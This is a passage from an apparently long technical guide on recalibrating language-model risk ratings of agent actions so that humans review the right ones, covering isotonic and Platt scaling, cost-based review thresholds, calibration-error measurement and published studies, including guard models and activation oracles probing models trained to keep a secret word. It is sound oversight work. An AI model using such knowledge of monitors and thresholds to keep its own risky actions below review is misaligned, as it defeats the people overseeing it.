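The running example has only four harmful actions at ratings of 30 and 50 combined. If the two ratings had the same true harm rate, at least three of the four would be rated 30 about 52% of the time, because more actions are rated 30 than 50. So the reversal isn't evidence of a real problem.

To test the whole order at once, a team can compare isotonic regression with a fit that allows any order:

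1. Give each rating its own harm rate and calculate how far the deviance falls below that of isotonic regression.
2. Simulate many new sets of labels from the isotonic forecasts, and repeat the calculation on each.
3. Count how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

In the running example, the difference is 0.29, and by a rough calculation about 40% of simulated sets would match or exceed it.

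With so few positives, a test like this will miss most real reversals. If one action rated 50 was harmful, a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject equal rates only if at least ten actions rated 30 were harmful. That is six times the harm rate, so passing the test rules out only a very large reversal. A team that suspects a pair of ratings is reversed can label more actions at those two ratings without biasing the harm rate at either one.

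The team can learn much more from the same labels by comparing types of action. In the table above, all four harmful actions were server commands, although only 125 of the 400 actions were. If both types had the same harm rate, this would happen about 0.9% of the time. The team has to choose the types before looking at the labels, because if it tries enough groupings, one will look this lopsided by chance.

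### Separate maps, extra features and better prompts

When types differ, an obvious remedy is to fit one map per type. In Shen's results, the best temperature for a single model, Qwen2.5 7B, was 0.97 on science exam questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. Across the 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could handle, the average calibration error was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination. Shen didn't test one temperature per model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would come from fitting to the model alone.

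Separate maps divide an already small number of harmful actions. A cheaper version shares the slope and gives each type its own intercept:

logit(p) = a · logit(r) + b(type)

Fitting a separate intercept for each type adds one parameter per extra type. A type with no harmful actions would get an intercept of minus infinity, so the team should penalise each intercept's distance from a shared value, as it would penalise the slope's distance from 1.

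Extra features extend the same idea. The risk scorer in *NEXUS* is a logistic regression on nine features of an agent's plan, including its length, its estimated cost, and whether it has irreversible steps, sensitive steps or steps that delete something. Applying Platt scaling to the scorer's output cut the calibration error about 6.5-fold on a synthetic benchmark of 428 plans. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a version for language models that grade text, which combines the grade and the length of the response into an index, then applies isotonic regression to the index instead of the grade. The order assumption then applies to the index, and the average forecast still matches the labels. Length helps because these judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. An agent team could use the type of action in place of length.

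Adding features can also make the order worse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a GPT-5 judge's scores pointed in the right direction in 66.3% of comparisons. Isotonic regression left this almost unchanged at 66.5%, but a boosted-tree model with extra features lowered it to 58.8%, because it had learned patterns in the calibration set that didn't hold where the decisions were made. With 20 harmful actions, a penalised logistic regression with one well-chosen feature is about the most a team should try.

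Histogram binning drops the order constraint and gives each rating its own harm rate, even if a higher rating ends up with a lower rate. It is a poor choice for the running example, which has too few harmful actions, and makes more sense for a rubric with a few labels and plenty of harmful actions under each. A team using the five-label rubric could bin by label instead of score, which would at least separate "Likely Mild Risk" from "Possible Severe Risk".

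If severity is the cause, changing the prompt is better than any of these. The team can ask the model separately for the probability of a defined harm and the size of the loss if it occurs, then recalibrate only the probability. The labels are for the actions, not the ratings, so the model can re-rate the same calibration set under the new prompt without new labels. But if the team tried dozens of prompts on the same 20 harmful actions, the best score would be mostly due to luck.

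### What a strictly increasing map can't change

A map is strictly increasing if a higher rating always gets a higher probability. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is when its slope is positive. A strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the actions' scores.

It also leaves the team with the same choice of review sets. Let g be the map, and suppose the team reviews every action with g(r) ≥ t. Let s be the lowest rating whose probability reaches t. The probabilities for all higher ratings also reach t, so the team reviews exactly the actions with r ≥ s. Conversely, reviewing actions with r ≥ s is the same as reviewing those with g(r) ≥ g(s). Shen proves the same result for models that can either answer a question or defer to a human.

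In the running example, a threshold on the raw ratings can send 0, 80, 200, 350, 600 or 1,000 actions to review. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling allow the same six choices. Isotonic regression gives ratings of 30 and 50 the same forecast, so no threshold on its forecasts can send exactly 350. It can remove many choices when the ratings are finer, and in Shen's experiments it merged most of the confidence levels.

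Teams that need only a ranking can therefore skip recalibration. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration error for its scores because all its results depend only on their order. Consistent with the proof, the median rank correlation between a language-model judge's grades and human grades in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

A team can also skip recalibration if it picks its threshold directly on labelled data, as *CORA* does for phone agents. *CORA* trains its risk score with extra weight on harmful actions because they are rare. That should push the scores above the true probabilities, but this doesn't matter because *CORA* then uses labelled actions to choose a threshold that keeps harm within a set budget.

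*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on phishing scores from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, with a target of flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails. Claude produced only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. For each model, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same results as a threshold on the raw scores. With Claude, all three flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of phishing emails.

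Temperature scaling could not have changed Bista and colleagues' result, because their thresholds depended only on the rank of the scores. They nevertheless conclude that standard calibration is ineffective on such scores. The overshoot from 1% to 4% is far too large to be chance, given the 1,705 legitimate emails in the set used to choose the threshold. One possible cause is that the threshold fell on a tied score, so every email with that score was flagged.

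Their alternative sets the threshold from 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. For each new email, they count how many of these scored at least as high, add one, and divide by 2,001. They flag the email if the result is at most 1%. With Claude, this flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and caught 87.5% of the bad ones. With GPT-4o, it flagged only 0.1% but caught just 56.4%, because lowering the threshold by one score would have flagged a whole group of emails with tied scores. Finer scores helped more than any map did. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs, it produced 105 different scores instead of 33, and the share of bad emails caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2% with almost no change in false alarms.

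A threshold chosen using labels is uncertain. Shen accounts for this by calculating an upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold, with a stricter confidence level because there are several to choose from. The running example has five candidate thresholds, so an overall confidence of 95% requires 99% for each. None of the 400 actions rated 10 was harmful, which gives an upper limit of about 1.1%. A team that wanted to guarantee a harm rate below 1% among unreviewed actions would have to review everything or collect more labels. Shen warns that this guarantee doesn't carry over to isotonic regression, because that method uses the labels to choose which ratings to merge.

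### When the threshold comes from costs

Recalibration becomes necessary when the threshold comes from costs instead of labels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent with calibrated confidence should escalate when its probability of being correct is below 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. For a risk score, this means:

review the action if p > cost of review / cost of harm

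This agrees with the earlier threshold of 1/25, because a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 24 for each miss is the same as a penalty of 1 for each review and 25 for each harm.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the probabilities always raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Even a small bias matters when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 1%, forecasts that are one percentage point too high would send almost every action to review.

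The loss from an action going wrong often varies between actions, and no single cut-off on the rating can work when it does. Suppose one action has a rating of 90 and a potential loss of 20 units, and another has a rating of 50 and a potential loss of 100. If the raw ratings are treated as probabilities, the expected losses are 18 and 50 units, so the second action looks more urgent. With Platt scaling, they are about 2.7 and 1.6 units, so the first is more urgent. A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the probabilities but can change the order of the expected losses.

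Letting the model decide when to escalate doesn't avoid the problem, because its decisions imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models an estimate of their predictive accuracy and recorded how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time at an accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that rate at 91%.

Now suppose each review costs 1 unit and each harmful action that gets through costs 100, so the threshold is 1%. The next table applies this threshold to the running example, again assuming that reviewers stop every harmful action they see.

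| Rule | Ratings reviewed | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, p > 1% | 50, 70, 90 | 350 | 3 | 650 |
| Isotonic regression, p ≥ 1% | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Isotonic regression, p > 1% | 70, 90 | 200 | 4 | 600 |

Isotonic regression gives the 400 actions rated 30 or 50 a forecast of exactly 1%, which is the review threshold, so reviewers see 600 actions if the code uses ≥ and 200 if it uses >. Both versions cost the same on these labels, because at the threshold a review costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent, but the first triples the workload. A rounding error in the last decimal place of the forecast could have the same effect, and so could the choice of smoothing. Laplace smoothing raises the forecast to 1.24%, which sends all 400 actions to review, while merging the bottom plateaus lowers it to 0.5%,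 which sends none.

Platt scaling's loss is 50 units higher here because it reviews the actions rated 50, which include one harmful action, and skips those rated 30, which include three. If the reversal is due to chance and the true rates are the ones Platt scaling forecasts, its rule would have a lower loss than either isotonic rule, by about 80 to 90 units on average. Four harmful actions are too few to tell whether the reversal is due to chance.

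They also can't show whether the plateau belongs above or below the threshold. The 95% range for its true harm rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%. Reviewing all 400 actions would waste about 240 units at the low end and save about 600 at the high end. Sending the tied actions to reviewers is safer if they have the time. Otherwise, the raw rating can break the tie, so that actions rated 50 are reviewed first.

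## How should calibration error be measured after fitting?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a fitted map's probabilities still are from the true harm rates. When harm is rare, though, ECE is largely noise and depends heavily on how a team groups the actions. Comparing log loss or Brier score on the same new actions is a better way to choose between two maps.

To calculate ECE, the team sorts the actions into bins by forecast. It then averages the gaps between forecast and outcome, weighting each bin by its number of actions:

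ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |average forecast in bin k − harm rate in bin k|

Here n is the total number of actions and nₖ is the number in bin k. The most popular choice is 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose the team uses ten equal-width bins to compute the ECE of the Platt map from the running example. The forecasts for ratings of 10, 30, 50 and 70 are all below 10%, so they share the first bin. The map predicts 9.2 harmful actions in that bin, and the data contain 10. At a rating of 90, it predicts 10.8, and the data also contain 10. The two gaps add up to about 1.5 harmful actions in 1,000, so the ECE is 0.0015. If the team instead compares predicted and actual counts at each rating separately, the gaps add up to 5.7 actions and the ECE is 0.0057, nearly four times as large.

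Both numbers are small, but so is the base rate, at 2%. A map that forecasts 0% for every action would have an ECE of 0.02 here, because its error equals the base rate. That ECE can therefore mean that the map is useless, although it would be good on a benchmark where half the cases are positive.

### Why a perfectly calibrated map gets a positive error

Imagine 128 cases in 15 equally filled bins, with every forecast near 10% and exactly right. Each bin holds eight or nine cases, so its observed rate can be 0%, about 12% or about 24%, but never 10%. For a bin of m cases with true rate p, the expected gap is roughly:

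√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p) / m)

With p = 0.1 and m = 8.5, this is 0.8 × 0.103, or about 0.08. That is the noise floor, the ECE a perfectly calibrated score would average on this test.

The bias comes from taking absolute values. If the observed rate is too high in one bin and too low in another, the errors add up instead of cancelling. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this folding, because the absolute value moves the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half.

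Sadatsafavi and colleagues show how much a small test sample can inflate measured calibration error, using data on 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a model to 8,830 patients and tested it on samples of the rest. The average absolute error was 0.0044 with 32,000 test patients and 0.0130 with 500, although the model was equally good in both tests. The second figure is barely above the noise floor of 0.0120 for a sample of 500. They measured the error from a smooth curve, so avoiding bins doesn't remove this bias.

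For the Platt map in the running example, the noise floor on 1,000 new actions is about 0.0071 when calculated rating by rating and about 0.0048 with ten equal-width bins. The 0.0057 above therefore doesn't indicate a problem. A team can find the floor for its own data by treating the forecasts as true probabilities, drawing random labels from them, calculating the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times.

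ECE's noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of actions, so ECE isn't a fair way to compare groups of different sizes. If a team has 2,000 test actions for its email agent and 200 for its server agent, and the forecasts are similar, the server agent's noise floor is about three times as high.

Small errors are also hard to detect. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. They spread the scores evenly between 0 and 1, so these figures don't apply directly to rare harms, but in the running example an error of 2 points would equal the base rate.

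### Why errors can cancel inside a bin

Binning can also hide a map's errors. Suppose half the actions in a bin have a forecast of 2% and a true harm rate of 8%, while the other half have a forecast of 8% and a true harm rate of 2%. The average forecast and the overall harm rate are both 5%, so the bin shows no error, although every forecast is wrong by 6 percentage points.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also prove that for any fixed bins and any continuous map that gives each input its own forecast, there is a population where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Such a population would be strange, but they found a milder version of the effect in real data. After they applied Platt scaling to an image classifier's confidence, the binned error on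 25,000 images was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Part of that increase may be noise, since finer bins hold fewer images.

This is easy to avoid with five ratings, because the team can compare each forecast with the harm rate among the cases that received it. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) check maps with few output values this way, without adding bins.

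Calibration error is harder to measure for token probabilities, because nearly every action gets its own forecast and a single label provides almost no information about the true rate there. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known impossibility result: no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error of a continuous map for every possible population, however many labels it has. Reporting that error therefore assumes that the true rate doesn't change sharply between neighbouring forecasts. This is usually reasonable for a risk score, but the labels can't prove it.

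Kumar and colleagues suggest changing the map so that its error becomes measurable. Their scaling-binning method has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve, such as Platt scaling, to one part of the calibration set.
2. Use a second part to choose bins that each contain the same number of actions.
3. Use a third part to calculate the average fitted forecast in each bin, and give that average to every action in the bin.

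Histogram binning uses the harm rate in each bin. Averaging the fitted forecasts in each bin instead gives a much less noisy estimate, because forecasts within a bin are similar while the labels are 0 or 1 and vary a lot. With 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class on an image dataset, averaging the forecasts gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning did.

The second and third steps use only the forecasts, so a team can run them on unlabelled actions and keep all its labels for the curve. This avoids splitting 20 harmful actions three ways, which would be a bad idea. The resulting forecasts are coarser, and if the curve has the wrong shape, the averages will be wrong too, but the team will be able to measure that error.

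### Testing on actions the map has not seen

Isotonic regression always has zero ECE on its own calibration set, so its lead over Platt scaling there (0 versus 0.0057) doesn't show which method will be better calibrated on new actions.

Suppose the team labels another 1,000 randomly chosen actions and, for simplicity, that this test set has the same number at each rating as before. The last two columns give the expected number of harmful actions under each map. The isotonic map was fitted with the two dummy actions described earlier, which keep its lowest forecast above zero.

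| Rating | Actions | Harmful | Platt scaling expects | Isotonic regression expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 250 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 120 | 6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 80 | 8 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 19 | 20.0 | 20.9 |

With one group per rating, the ECE is 0.0053 for Platt scaling and 0.0029 for isotonic regression. An ordinary ECE calculation groups by forecast instead, which combines ratings of 30 and 50 under isotonic regression because they have the same forecast. The expected number of harmful actions in the combined group is 4.0 and the actual number is 4, so the errors at the two ratings cancel and the ECE for isotonic regression falls to 0.0019. The ECE for Platt scaling stays at 0.0053 because its five forecasts are all different.

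The lower number is correct, because calibration concerns the actions that share a forecast, and the 400 actions with a forecast of 1% have a harm rate of 1%. But the comparison is uneven, since one map has merged the ratings and the other hasn't. Grouping both maps by the original rating removes that difference. Even then, both results are below the noise floor of 0.0071, so they don't show that either map is better.

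A team that can't get a second set of labels can use cross-fitting instead. It splits the labelled actions into five parts, fits the map on four and uses that map to forecast the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every action a forecast from a map fitted without its label. Actions from the same task should stay in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of the fitting data. The five maps may give the same rating slightly different forecasts, which is another reason to group by rating.

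Cross-fitting tests the fitting method, and in the running example each fit uses about 16 of the 20 harmful actions. The team would fit the map it deploys on all 20, so that map should do slightly better on average.

### Choosing the bins

For continuous scores, the team has to group forecasts into bins. Using more bins reduces how much over- and underestimates cancel within each bin, but makes each bin's estimate noisier. Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, derive an optimal number of bins that grows like n^(1/3), assuming that the true rate changes smoothly with the forecast. For n = 1,000 actions, that suggests roughly ten bins, although the theory doesn't specify the constant. Even then, the estimation error shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/3), the same slow rate as isotonic regression on near-continuous scores.

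Equal-width bins are a poor choice for rare harms. In the running example, 92% of the actions land in the first of ten bins, and eight of the other nine are empty. Roelofs and colleagues compared equal-width bins with bins that each hold the same number of cases, using simulated data that resembled the outputs of ten image classifiers and had a known true error. The equally filled bins gave less biased estimates for each binned measure they tried.

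Equally filled bins can combine different forecasts at the top of the scale, which is a problem when most of the harm is there. With 1,000 actions in ten bins, the top bin would hold all 80 actions rated 90 (forecast 13.5%) and 20 of those rated 70 (forecast 3.7%). A separate bin for the highest scores would avoid this, provided the team sets its edge before looking at the labels.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of bins automatically. The rule starts with two equally filled bins and adds more until the observed rates no longer rise from each bin to the next, then keeps the last number for which they did. ECE calculated this way picked the best of three recalibration methods for seven of the ten image classifiers, whereas the usual binned ECE did so for only three. The usual ECE can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong method, and Roelofs and colleagues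 suggest that its bias may have affected the conclusions of Guo and colleagues' comparison. But the rule assumes that the true rates never fall as the forecast rises, so it may stop early if some ratings really are in the wrong order.

A single average also doesn't show where the error is. Gupta and Ramdas draw a *validity plot*, which shows what share of cases have a forecast within a given distance of the observed rate. For the Platt map on the test set, 80% of the actions are within 0.3 percentage points and 92% are within 1.3 points. The remaining 8% are the actions rated 90, which are off by about 3.5 points and are the most likely to go to a reviewer. The plot doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low, and it has the same noise as ECE.

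### Subtracting the noise

Noise is easiest to remove from the squared calibration error. If a group of nₖ actions has forecast pₖ and observed harm rate hₖ, the debiased estimator is:

Σ (nₖ / n) × [(pₖ − hₖ)² − hₖ(1 − hₖ) / (nₖ − 1)]

The first part is the squared gap, and the second estimates how large it would be from chance alone. For the Platt map on the test set, the squared gaps add up to 0.000116, equivalent to a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points. Subtracting the noise terms, which add up to 0.000163, gives a slightly negative result that the team should treat as zero. For the raw ratings, the squared error was about 0.16, and subtracting the noise would make no visible difference.

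Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology and proved that the number of labels it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found it less biased than their own measure on perfectly calibrated maps, but their measure did better on miscalibrated maps, which are more typical. Neither measure can detect errors that cancel within a bin.

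The absolute error needs a different correction. Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested four, and Global Inversion removed the most bias. It assumes that the true gaps are the observed gaps shrunk by a single factor, and it finds the factor that would reproduce the observed average after noise is added. If the observed average is already below the noise floor, as the Platt map's 0.0053 is, the corrected error is zero.

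In the heart attack data with 500 patients, this correction reduced the average error from 0.0130 to 0.0067, which is still too high but much closer to the 0.0039 it gave with 32,000 patients. In some simulations with moderate miscalibration, it overcorrected. The team should therefore report the raw and corrected values together.

Correcting for noise also matters for confidence intervals. A bootstrap resamples the test set many times with replacement and recalculates the error each time. An average of absolute gaps is essentially never zero, so the ordinary interval excludes zero even for a perfectly calibrated map. If the team corrects the error in each resample, the interval can include zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues have not yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

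### Newer estimators

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure calibration error by trying to recalibrate the forecasts a second time. If a second map can improve them on new data, the first map left some error behind. The method splits the test set into parts, fits the second map on all but one and checks it on the part left out. With forecast p and label y, each left-out action contributes:

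- y − p if the second map raises the forecast
- p − y if the second map lowers it

The average of these values estimates the absolute calibration error. It depends on whether the second map raises or lowers each forecast, but not by how much. For ratings of 90, the Platt forecast is 13.5% and the test harm rate is 10%. If the second map lowers that forecast, these actions contribute about 3.5 points each on average, and if it raises the forecast, they contribute about −3.5. Because the second map is fitted without the labels it is checked against, noise can't systematically inflate the estimate, which on average is at or below the true error.

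The test used 176 two-class classifiers with artificial labels, so the true error was known. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The default version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the absolute error but 37% of the squared error. Ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins was statistically tied with default V-ECE on absolute error, so a team with plenty of data and well-chosen bins may gain little from switching to V-ECE.

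With 19 harmful test actions, V-ECE would have to estimate the direction of each error from about 15 of them at a time. It will often get the direction wrong and return a value near zero, so such a value is weak evidence of good calibration. The default second map is also an ensemble of decision trees, which is far too flexible for so few cases. Beta calibration is a better choice, and it was slightly more accurate for the absolute error in the benchmark.

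V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, but these terms are easy to misread when harm is rare. Every Platt forecast here is below 50%, so an "overconfident" forecast overstates the chance that the action is harmless, which means its probability of harm is too low.

Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average over nearby forecasts and chooses the width of that average automatically. This avoids arbitrary bin edges, but Berta and colleagues point out that it measures a smoothed quantity instead of the calibration error itself. That may partly explain why it was significantly less accurate than V-ECE in their benchmark. With most forecasts between 0.2% and 4%, a wide average could blend nearly all of them together, much as the first equal-width bin does.

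The ranking approach of Chatterjee and Barber needs no bins or smoothing width. It sorts the actions by forecast, subtracts each forecast from its label, multiplies each difference by the next one, and averages the products. If the forecasts near some point are all too low, neighbouring differences tend to be positive, so their products are positive on average. If the forecasts are right, the products average zero. In expectation, this average never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and for a fixed map it approaches that error as the number of actions grows.

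The method's test for perfect calibration has little power when harm is rare. If the forecasts were finely spaced with about the same spread as the Platt map's, a test on 1,000 actions at the 5% level would reject perfect calibration only when the estimate exceeded about 0.0019. That corresponds to a typical error of more than 4 percentage points, twice the base rate.

The basic version also assumes that no two forecasts are equal. It therefore doesn't suit a five-point rating scale or the plateaus of isotonic regression, where ties make the order of the list arbitrary. Averaging the products over every pair of actions that share a forecast would solve this, and the result is exactly the debiased estimator's term for that group. For a coarse rating scale, a team can therefore use the debiased estimator instead.

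### Comparing two maps

A team can choose between two maps by comparing their Brier scores on new actions. Of the three parts of the expected Brier score described earlier, only the mapping error differs between maps of the same ratings, so the difference in Brier scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in the maps' squared errors. This comparison requires no bins and no estimate of either map's calibration error. Log loss works the same way but penalizes a forecast near zero more heavily when harm occurs.

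1. Fit both maps and fix every setting, including any clipping value, before looking at the test labels.
2. For each test action, calculate the loss under each map and subtract one from the other.
3. Average the differences, and bootstrap the actions to get a 95% interval. If actions come from shared tasks, resample whole tasks.
4. Compare the total number of harmful actions each map expects with the number observed.
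5. Check the highest ratings separately, with an interval for their harm rate.

The table shows the scores on the invented test set. ECE here groups the actions that share a forecast.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.0799 | 0.01797 | 0.0053 |
| Isotonic regression | infinite | 0.01791 | 0.0030 |
| Isotonic regression with dummy actions | 0.0794 | 0.01790 | 0.0019 |
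| Constant 2% | 0.0941 | 0.01864 | 0.0010 |

The constant forecast has the lowest ECE, so a team that chose its map by ECE would choose a useless one. Plain isotonic regression has an infinite log loss because it assigned zero probability of harm to an action rated 10 that was harmful.

The log loss of Platt scaling is 0.0005 higher than that of isotonic regression with dummy actions. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.0019 to 0.0029 by a normal approximation, and a bootstrap should give roughly the same result. Because the interval includes zero, this test doesn't show which map is better. If the difference stayed the same, the interval would need about 26,000 labelled actions to exclude zero. The Brier scores differ by 0.00007, with an interval from about −0.0001 to 0.0002.

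The two maps' losses need to be paired action by action. The standard error of Platt scaling's log loss alone is about 0.015, mostly because a few harmful actions carry large penalties. Both maps incur similar penalties on the same actions, so most of that variation cancels in the subtraction, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.0012. Comparing two separate confidence intervals would miss differences that the paired test could detect.

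Even compared with a constant forecast, Platt scaling lowers log loss by only 0.014, with an interval from about 0.002 to 0.027. The 19 harmful actions in the test are just enough to show that the ratings are useful at all. These intervals treat the fitted maps as fixed. To measure how much the result depends on the calibration set, the team would also have to resample that set and refit both maps each time.

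Overall, Platt scaling predicts 20 harmful actions and isotonic regression with dummies predicts 20.9, compared with 19 observed. The 95% interval for the true base rate runs from 1.2% to 2.9%, so neither total is a concern. If the test set oversampled harmful actions, the team would need to reweight the actions to their normal frequencies before making this check or the loss comparison.

The highest ratings need their own check because they contribute little to any average. At a rating of 90, 8 of the 80 test actions were harmful, which gives an interval of about 5% to 18%. The two maps' forecasts, 13.5% and 12.3%, are both inside it. At a rating of 70, their forecasts are 3.7% and 5.0%, on either side of the 4% review threshold. Combining the calibration and test sets gives 12 harmful actions out of 240, or 5%, but the interval still runs from about 3% to 8.5%. More labels would be most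 useful at this rating because it is the only one where the choice of map changes which actions get reviewed.

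## What have comparisons on language-model scores found?

The closest evidence on action-risk ratings comes from five studies of related scores. None of them fits temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression to a language model's own ratings of proposed actions, so their results apply only partly to such ratings.

Shen recalibrated small models' stated confidence in multiple-choice answers, and *NEXUS* recalibrated a risk score for agents' plans. Hu (*Safety-Flag*, 2026) had models decide whether to flag content as harmful. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, 2026) studied activation oracles, language models that describe another model's internal state in words. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, 2026) asked models for the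 probability that a biological hypothesis was true.

| Study | Score | Label | Cases per fit | Test cases | Rarer outcome | Maps tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | stated confidence, 0 to 100 | answer is correct | 200 | 617 or 1,271 | 8–49% | all three |
| *NEXUS* | logistic regression on plan features | plan is unsafe | 60 | 128 | 20% | Platt, isotonic |
| Hu | probability of the "flag" answer | content is harmful | about 700 | about 700 | about 50% | temperature |
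| Torrielli and colleagues | several confidence scores | oracle names the right word | 3,000 | 3,000 | 35–41% | all three, beta |
| Igoe and colleagues | stated probability | experiment supports the hypothesis | 1,000 | 2,000 per field | 50% | Platt |

Igoe and colleagues collected stated probabilities, which are the closest in form to a risk rating, and *NEXUS* has the most relevant labels, but no study has both. In all five studies, the rarer outcome is at least four times as common as harm is in the running example.

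Hu reports that in 2024 Liu and colleagues audited nine guard models, which are safety classifiers, on twelve benchmarks. They found that the models were overconfident and tested several corrections, including temperature scaling. Hu's newer test includes four guard models, whose calibration error averaged 0.13 on benchmarks outside their known training data, compared with 0.21 for general-purpose models. Although the guard models were better calibrated on average, two of the four missed a third or more of the harmful items.

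### Scores that need an intercept

Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions from ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are common misconceptions. The correct option originally came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so Shen shuffled the options to keep a model from scoring 100% by always choosing A. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and Shen fitted Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for each of the 22 combinations of model and task.

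In eight combinations, the best temperature reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed. The models were right less than half the time but their stated confidence was high, and temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. The table shows the average calibration error (ECE) for these eight combinations and for the rest.

| Combinations | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
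|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at the temperature limit | 0.552 | 0.209 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Other 14 | 0.224 | 0.072 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Gemma 3 1B on ARC is the most extreme case. It answered only 25.5% of questions correctly, and its raw error was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, near that method's theoretical minimum of 0.245, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Five of the eight errors landed within one percentage point of the minimum and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, although Shen reports that all eight were within one point. The larger errors are still consistent with the theory, which only sets a lower limit on the error. Even at T = 100, temperature scaling leaves a stated confidence of 99% slightly above 50%, at 51.1%.

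Platt scaling's advantage was much smaller in the other 14 combinations. Across all 22, Platt scaling had a lower error than temperature scaling in 15, had a higher error in six and tied in one. Its error was never more than 0.019 higher. If anything, the comparison favoured temperature scaling, because Shen chose T to minimise the ECE itself instead of log loss.

Recalibration can also worsen a score that is already well calibrated. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.8% of the ARC questions correctly with a raw error of 0.023, and all three maps increased that error, to between 0.028 and 0.033. At that accuracy, 200 calibration questions would include about 16 wrong answers, slightly fewer than the 20 harmful actions in the running example. With so few wrong answers, the average of the fitted forecasts is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size matters when the raw error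 is about 2 points, but not when ratings average 34.6% and the base rate is 2%.

Torrielli and colleagues also found that an intercept was needed, in a different setting. They used models trained to keep one of 20 words secret, and asked an oracle to name the word from a model's internal activations. They compared several ways of measuring the oracle's confidence. The next table shows the calibration error for an oracle built on Qwen3 8B, with a random half of the 6,000 cases used for fitting.

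| Confidence score | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle states | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Probability among 20 listed words | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Temperature scaling did nearly as well as Platt scaling on the agreement score, whose overall level was already about right. It left a large error in the stated number and the answer-word probability, both of which had started far off.

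The calibration error of 0.009 for the stated confidence is misleadingly low. The oracle's stated confidence was almost 100% nearly every time, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Platt scaling turned it into a nearly constant forecast of about 41%, the oracle's accuracy, which users can't use to decide which answers to trust.

### What Platt scaling gains on stated probabilities

Igoe and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent frontier models. They built 96,000 questions from drug, gene-editing and human-genetics data. In a typical question, the model reads up to 16 earlier results and states the probability that a drug increases the activity of a given gene in a given cell type. The answer comes from an experiment the model hasn't seen.

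Each model had a separate Platt map for each of the three fields. The map was fitted on half of the field's 2,000 test questions and applied to the other half, and then the halves were swapped. The table shows five of the seven models, with scores averaged over the three fields.

| Model | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
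| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
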